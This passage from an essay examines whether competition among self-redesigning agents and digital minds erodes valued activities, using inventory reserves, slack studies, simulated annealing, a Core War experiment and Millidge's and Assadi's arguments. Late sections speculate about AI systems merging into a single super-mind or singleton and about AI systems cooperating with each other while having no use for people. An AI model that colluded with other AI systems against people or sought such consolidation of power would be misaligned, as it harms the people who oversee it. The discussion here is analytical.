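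Other carmakers kept smaller stocks because spare parts reduce profit margins (Fortune, 2022). When a global chip shortage began, their stocks ran down quickly. The U.S. Department of Commerce found that the median chip buyer's stock fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Carmakers made nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected that year, and the department cites an estimate of more than $210 billion in lost revenue.

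Toyota's reserve delayed the effects of the shortage, though closer relationships with its suppliers also helped. Such a reserve can cost much less than the losses it prevents. Suppose each car needs $500 of chips and earns $3,000 in profit, and storing and financing stock costs 10% of its value a year. Four months' supply then adds about $17 to the cost of each car. If a shortage would otherwise stop a tenth of a year's production, the reserve pays for itself by preventing one such shortage every 18 years. A manager who expected to change jobs in five years might still prefer to save the $17 per car.

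### Room to look for something better

In 1991 the organization theorist James March distinguished exploitation, which means using and refining what already works, from exploration, which includes search, experiment and play. He argued that organizations tend to do too much exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain, and that this improves them in the short run but may ruin them in the long run.

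March built a computer model of a company in which the official beliefs and the members' own beliefs influenced each other. If new members adopted the official beliefs quickly, the company soon settled on beliefs that were partly wrong. If they learned more slowly, some kept their unusual ideas long enough for the company to adopt the good ones, and its official beliefs ended up more accurate.

Exploration often requires accepting something worse for a while, as with the three-part eye. Engineers call such a problem a rugged landscape, with many separate peaks of good design and worse designs between them. A common method of search by computer, called simulated annealing, avoids getting stuck on a low peak by sometimes accepting a worse design. The chance of accepting a drop of d points is

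e^(−d/T)

where T measures how loose the selection is. Suppose an agent's present design scores 100 and a much better one scores 110, but the only way to reach it is through a design that scores 98. The agent has to accept a drop of 2 points to leave its present design. To abandon the better one later, it would have to accept a drop of 12.

| Looseness (T) | Chance of accepting the drop of 2 | Chance of accepting the drop of 12 |
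|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1 | 14% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 82% | 30% |

At T = 0.2 the agent rarely leaves its first design. At T = 10 it leaves easily but can't settle on the better one. At T = 1 it usually crosses after a few attempts and then stays. Engineers often start such a search with a high T and gradually lower it. A self-designer that did the same would allow itself a lot of slack early on and much less once it had found a good design.

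Real designs may need less slack than this example suggests. A reader of *Studies On Slack* notes that if a design can change in a huge number of directions, it is trapped only if every one of those changes would make it worse, which may be rare.

In a 1996 study, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked managers in the foreign subsidiaries of two multinational companies how much their department's output would suffer if it lost 10% of its staff time or budget. Departments whose output would hardly suffer were counted as having a lot of slack. The managers also described their recent innovations. Innovation was highest in departments with an intermediate amount of slack. Nohria and Gulati argued that people without slack can't try anything uncertain, while people with too much keep bad projects going.

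Their results came from managers' estimates at one point in time, so successful innovation may have created some of the slack. Later tests suggest that the kind of slack also matters. Scott Geiger and Luke Cashen (2002) found a similar peak in innovation for resources that a firm had available or could recover from its operations, but innovation rose steadily with a firm's unused ability to borrow. Justin Tan and Mike Peng (2003) found that Chinese firms with more uncommitted resources performed better, while those with more slack already absorbed into their costs performed worse. A company acting on these studies might hold more cash and employ fewer underused staff.

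Alexander offers Bell Labs as an example of what slack can produce. The laboratory invented the transistor and the Unix operating system while its parent company, AT&T, had a monopoly. But another reader points out that a monopoly gets the credit for nearly everything its industry invents. If a monopoly produces ten inventions a year and ten smaller companies would have produced two each, the monopoly looks five times as inventive as any of them, even though together they would have produced twice as many inventions.

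### Reserves without leisure

An agent that redesigned itself to win would try to keep whichever reserves helped it compete, in the form that used the fewest resources, and would monitor how they were used. According to Fortune (2021), Toyota has a database that maps its suppliers and their suppliers, and has cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Its stock of chips is unused capacity, but employees can't use it to take time off.

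Unlike other reserves, people on standby have to do something while they wait. Firefighters may play cards between calls, which costs the fire service almost nothing as long as they have to be at the station anyway. An employer whose workers were software could pause them instead. If a saved copy could start work within a second, the employer would have no reason to keep it running, and it would experience nothing while it waited.

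Spare computers might leave more room for activities that don't pay. Suppose a company of emulations keeps 10% of its computers free for emergencies. It has already paid for them, so it could let workers use them for concerts and stop the concerts whenever it needed the machines. The concerts would cost only the electricity and whatever the company could have earned by renting the computers out on the same terms. If hardly anyone wanted to rent machines that could be withdrawn at any moment, the concerts would be cheap. But they would still use some electricity, which a rival could save by turning its spare machines off.

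Better forecasts would also reduce the need for reserves. In the example of good and bad years, an agent that knew what was coming could specialize before every good year and hedge before every bad one. It would grow by a factor of √(2.0 × 0.9) = 1.34 a year, about 24% higher than the permanent hedger's factor.

*The fitness value of information* shows how large such a gain can be. If ten environments are equally likely and each form of an organism survives in only one, a population divided evenly among ten forms keeps a tenth of its members. If a cue rules out five of the environments, the population can divide itself among the five remaining forms and keep a fifth. The cue carries one bit of information and doubles the number of survivors, and no one-bit cue can more than double long-run growth. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) adds that the gain is smaller if the information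 takes resources to acquire, arrives late, or is hard to use.

Forecasts also have to be fairly reliable. An agent that had to commit completely to one strategy should specialize after a forecast of a good year only if such forecasts are right more than about 72% of the time. In a competitive world, many shocks come from rivals, who have a reason to be hard to predict, so hedging against these shocks will remain useful.

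An agent with many copies can also spread its risks geographically. If it has copies in 1,000 places with independent weather and redistributes its resources every year, all the copies can be specialists. The group will grow by close to 15% a year, while a group of hedgers will grow by 10%. The agent only has to hedge against shocks that hit everywhere at once, such as a fault in software that all the copies use.

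Foresight can also replace some of the search that slack once made possible, since a designer that has simulated the design scoring 110 can build it directly. Running the simulations takes computing power, but that is an ordinary research expense, and the designer can hold every working copy to a strict standard in the meantime.

### How much room exploration needs

An agent can supervise its own search only so closely. To approve only the projects that will succeed, it would have to know the results in advance, and then there would be nothing to discover. It can set a total budget and review projects periodically, but between reviews somebody has to be free to follow an idea that may lead nowhere.

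Bell Labs gave its researchers this freedom within limits. According to a passage that a commenter on *Studies On Slack* attributes to James Fisk, the laboratory's president, researchers could start work in a new area, and others would join if it looked promising. If the area did not interest the company, the researchers would eventually have to return to approved work or leave. Managers gave senior scientists more time than new ones, but they asked even Karl Jansky, whose work there had begun radio astronomy, to change his line of research.

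Alexander suggests that competition can create more generous arrangements. A university that gives its best researchers permanent jobs may get better work from them over a lifetime than one that reviews them every year. If so, competition between universities should favour tenure, even though competition between researchers would not. A reader objects that universities existed for centuries before tenure, and that teachers won it by organizing in the 19th century. On that account, tenure came from bargaining, whether or not it also helps universities compete.

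A rough calculation shows how hard it could be to detect the effect of free time on exploratory research. Suppose a company of emulations spends 10% of its resources on exploratory projects, and one project in 20 succeeds, returning 40 times its cost. If the researchers spend a fifth of their time playing music, the success rate falls from 5% to 4%. The projects are still worth funding, because they return 1.6 times their cost on average. By the rule used earlier for trials of self-redesign, the company would need about 7,000 projects with music and 7,000 without to detect the difference. At 100 projects a year, that would take 140 years.

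The music would use 2% of the company's resources, or about 14 minutes of each worker's 12-hour day if everyone shared the time equally. In practice the researchers would have almost two and a half hours a day, and everyone else would have none. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the company can see from its computer logs that someone is playing the piano, without waiting for results. It might ban the piano without ever knowing whether the music helped. If it could run thousands of copies of each project, it could find out quickly whether the music helped.

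The company cannot so easily supervise a researcher's choice of what to investigate. If it knew which questions were worth asking, it could assign them. Where it doesn't, it has to rely on somebody's judgement or on a lottery, which would need no curiosity. Another commenter says that Alan Kay, who worked at Xerox's research centre, favoured hiring excellent people and letting them choose their own goals. If people who love a subject have better judgement about it than a lottery or an indifferent program, competitors have a reason to employ minds that love it and to leave them alone between reviews. This would protect an interest in unsolved problems as long as there were some that no cheaper method could find, but it gives an employer no reason to let the researcher spend time with her friends.

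## Whether competing self-designers end up alike

People who fear that competition will remove everything we value often imagine that competitors will all end up with the same efficient design. Hanson complains in *Earth a Status Report* that Alexander has neither evidence nor a theoretical proof that our descendants will have to give up everything they value to exist. The AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in a December 2025 talk in San Diego, posted as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He argued that fierce competition tends to produce variety and that it created many human values.

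### Why one plankton doesn't take over

The ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, even though they compete for sunlight in an environment that is much the same from place to place. If hard competition always led to one best design, a single kind should have displaced all the others long ago.

Millidge offers several reasons why competing species stay diverse. Improving an ability usually brings smaller and smaller benefits, so a species with a small lead can't easily turn it into total victory. Energy is limited, and an organism can't put the same energy into both speed and armour, which encourages species to specialize. Each species also creates openings for others, as trees do for climbing animals.

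Millidge relies most on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others benefit from evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Rare species with unusual strategies do better because nothing has adapted to them. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone trying to take over.

Suppose a population contains a fast design of software agent and a slow one. The fast design would grow 10% faster per generation if it were very rare, but hackers concentrate on whatever is common. Its advantage is therefore 10% minus 12.5% of its share of the population:

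| Fast design's share | Its growth advantage |
|---|---|
| 10% | +8.75% |
| 40% | +5% |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.9% |

The fast design spreads until it makes up 80% of the population and then stops, so the slow design survives at 20%.

Now suppose the slow design also makes music, which slows its growth by another 1%. It still survives, although its share falls to 12%, and it could survive any handicap below 2.5%. But it survives because hackers ignore it, and they would also ignore a slow design that made no music. If somebody built one, it would grow 1% faster than the musical version and eventually replace it. The population would still contain two designs, but neither would make music. The music would last only if it helped protect the design from hackers or was useful in some other way.

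### Programs that evolve to fight

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate lines of competitors become alike when a designer keeps improving them. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place.

The competitors were programs, called warriors, for the 1984 game Core War. Warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction each. They can overwrite any cell, including one that holds an opponent's code. A warrior can kill an opponent by planting an instruction that stops any program that runs it, and the last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter these instructions throughout the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

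A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. Each of 96 separate runs began with a different human-written warrior. The model had to produce a new warrior that could beat it, then another that could beat the earlier champions, and so on. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in training.

Champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of these opponents. Across the separate runs, they also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

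The convergence in behaviour was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model, so the champions may have become more alike partly because of that model's tendencies. The researchers compared champions by their results, so two that looked alike may have fought differently.

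In the experiment, one warrior sometimes beat a second, which beat a third, which beat the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles can preserve variety through frequency-dependent selection, because whichever type is common, another can spread by beating it. The number of cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest. Self-designers that kept good records could train against every rival they had ever met, so they might lose some of the variety that these cycles maintain in nature.

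Competition leaves room for differences in code that don't affect the result, so two agents could compete in the same way while caring about different things. But most of the activities people value take time, which can affect the result. A warrior runs only one instruction per turn. If it used some of its turns to compose a tune, it would have fewer left for fighting, and a version without the tune would have an advantage.

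### Whether competition made people kind

Millidge's stronger claim is that competition produces kindness, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight among themselves. On his account, affection and friendship evolved because an animal with allies is more likely to survive. Anger leads individuals to punish cheats, and envy helps stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Cultures later turned such drives into ideas like honour, justice and liberalism, which help much larger groups cooperate. Other mammals seem to have similar drives, so he thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar values.

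Repetition can make selfish agents cooperate even in the doping game, where a runner gains 10 by doping against a clean rival but each loses 20 if both dope. Suppose two runners race repeatedly, learn after each race who doped, and play tit-for-tat, staying clean in the first race and then copying what the rival did in the previous one. A runner who instead dopes in every race gains 10 in the first and loses 20 in each later one. Staying clean leaves a runner better off if the chance of another race is always more than one in three.

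Millidge thinks slack, by contrast, mostly produces drift. Most changes to a well-adapted creature make it worse, so creatures that are not under selection tend to lose abilities and acquire oddities that nobody values. This is a good objection to the idea that slack creates good values by itself. But slack can protect a love of music that people already have.

Even if competition created a value, it may not preserve it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi notes that whales no longer have feet and suggests that digital minds might likewise lose whatever stops being useful. Millidge's account of the origin of kindness is plausible, but it supports predictions only if the conditions that made kindness useful continue.

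### What cooperation depends on

Millidge says that agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest has little reason to cooperate. Suppose one agent holds 30% of all power and seven others hold 10% each. It is stronger than any of them, but any four together can stop it. If it held 60%, it could ignore them all. Millidge thinks AI might create very large gaps in power, though he stresses that being stronger than any other agent is very different from being stronger than all of them combined.

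Agents also need something to gain from one another. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to trade. An AI system whose only goal is paperclips and another whose only goal is staples may have much less to offer each other.

Agents that cooperate need to communicate and to remember who cheated. AI systems might do both far better than people, by passing thoughts directly to one another and never forgetting a broken promise, so Millidge thinks they could be extremely cooperative. But if they could read one another's minds perfectly, cheating might become impossible. Many human values exist to prevent cheating and would then lose their function, which Millidge thinks might be a good thing.

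Assadi is less sure that such monitoring will be possible, since future AI systems may find their own workings as hard to read as people find their brains. He describes a 2015 contest to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked trustworthy to expert judges but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

Another condition is that agents can't calculate everything. Millidge regards rules such as "don't steal" as summaries of calculations that people have no time to make, which would usually show that stealing hurts the thief in the end. An agent with enough computing power could work out the consequences of each theft separately. It might still decide never to steal, but it wouldn't need a value against stealing.

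Finally, people cooperate as separate individuals, but AI systems might merge. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer new land had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without the usual problems of trust, groups of minds might grow into "super-minds", as single cells once joined to form animals. Eventually only one might remain, which would amount to a singleton.

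Millidge expects that a super-mind that others merge into will need values that appeal to them, much as liberal societies attracted people with different beliefs. A reader of the talk replied that the merged mind's values could simply reflect each side's bargaining power. If the super-mind wanted paperclips and a newcomer with 1% of the bargaining power wanted staples, the merged mind might care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both could be better off.

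Distance would limit these mergers. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a mind spread across both systems would need more than eight years for one exchange between its halves. Millidge thinks it would have to send out successors that made their own decisions, and their values might drift from its own. This could produce more variety, but not necessarily of a kind that anyone wanted.

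### Cooperation without friendship

Another reader of Millidge's talk objected that strategic allies are not friends, because allies cooperate only as long as it is useful, while friends care about each other for their own sake. The reader added that even a habit of cooperating is fragile, because people easily drop habits that stop helping them, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar.

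Suppose two allies each gain 10 a year from working together, and one gets a chance to steal 60 and end the alliance. A calculating ally won't steal if the alliance would otherwise last eight more years, because it would lose 80, but it will steal if only five years remain, because it would lose only 50. A good friend would refuse in both cases. For the first few years, an observer might not be able to tell the friend from the calculating ally.

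As in the bargains that Miller and colleagues describe, this difference could give real friendship an advantage if others can see what an agent cares about. But there are other ways to make an ally reliable, such as a deposit. An ally that would forfeit a deposit of 11 by stealing would gain only 49 from the theft, and would keep its word even with five years left. Assadi mentions deposits like this as a way to enforce treaties. A deposit works even if the ally doesn't care about its partner, and competitors would have a reason to use whichever method took fewer resources.

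A reply in the same discussion conceded that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, but said that it can, and did in human evolution. Someone else answered that it produced goodness among humans of similar power, and that the way people have treated other animals is not encouraging. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that AI systems that cooperate with each other would also cooperate with people, because they might be loyal to one another and have no use for us.

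### Whether competition decides the future

Assadi asks how likely competition is to determine the long-run future at all. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering does. Farmers therefore became more numerous and tended to win fights over land, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Nearly everyone ended up living by farming without anybody having chosen that outcome for humanity. (Farming societies still differed greatly in language, religion and music, so they became alike only in some respects.)

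Competition seems weaker today, but Assadi gives reasons to think this may not last. Like Hanson, he argues that incomes can't grow forever on limited resources, and that population growth could later push incomes back to subsistence. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the most competitive practices everywhere, but there would be time for this if progress slowed. Competition could also change what people and their successors want, so a later generation that gained the power to choose might not choose what we would.

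He also sees reasons for hope. Some constitutions and religions have lasted a long time without seeming to be the most competitive. AI systems need not age or die, and they could preserve a society's values by checking their copies for errors, as Bostrom suggested for emulations. People who lived indefinitely would not have to hand power to successors with different values.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which carries the same risk of permanent tyranny as Bostrom's singleton. The second is strong agreements between separate powers, like the one among fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them. The third is defence becoming so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals, much as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships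 that could reach them.

If competition must win without any of these, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

This assumes that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI first. If someone put the three probabilities on the right at 70%, 60% and 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21%. To get this minimum below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 79% chance of appearing if the ones before it failed. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but he shows that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence.

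However, the formula also assumes that unrestrained competition would lead somewhere almost nobody would choose, which Millidge disputes. If competition alone had a 20% chance of producing a world people would have chosen, the minimum would fall from 21% to about 17%. Assadi accepts that fitness and goodness may be related, since the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, but he thinks it would be strange to assume they match perfectly.

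Even a very diverse future might contain little that people value. One reader of Millidge's talk gives the example of corporations, which have identities, guard their reputations and make agreements. These qualities are useful, but the reader doesn't care about corporations for their own sake. A world of only corporations could have as many kinds of corporation as the ocean has kinds of plankton, and still have nobody in it to enjoy that variety.
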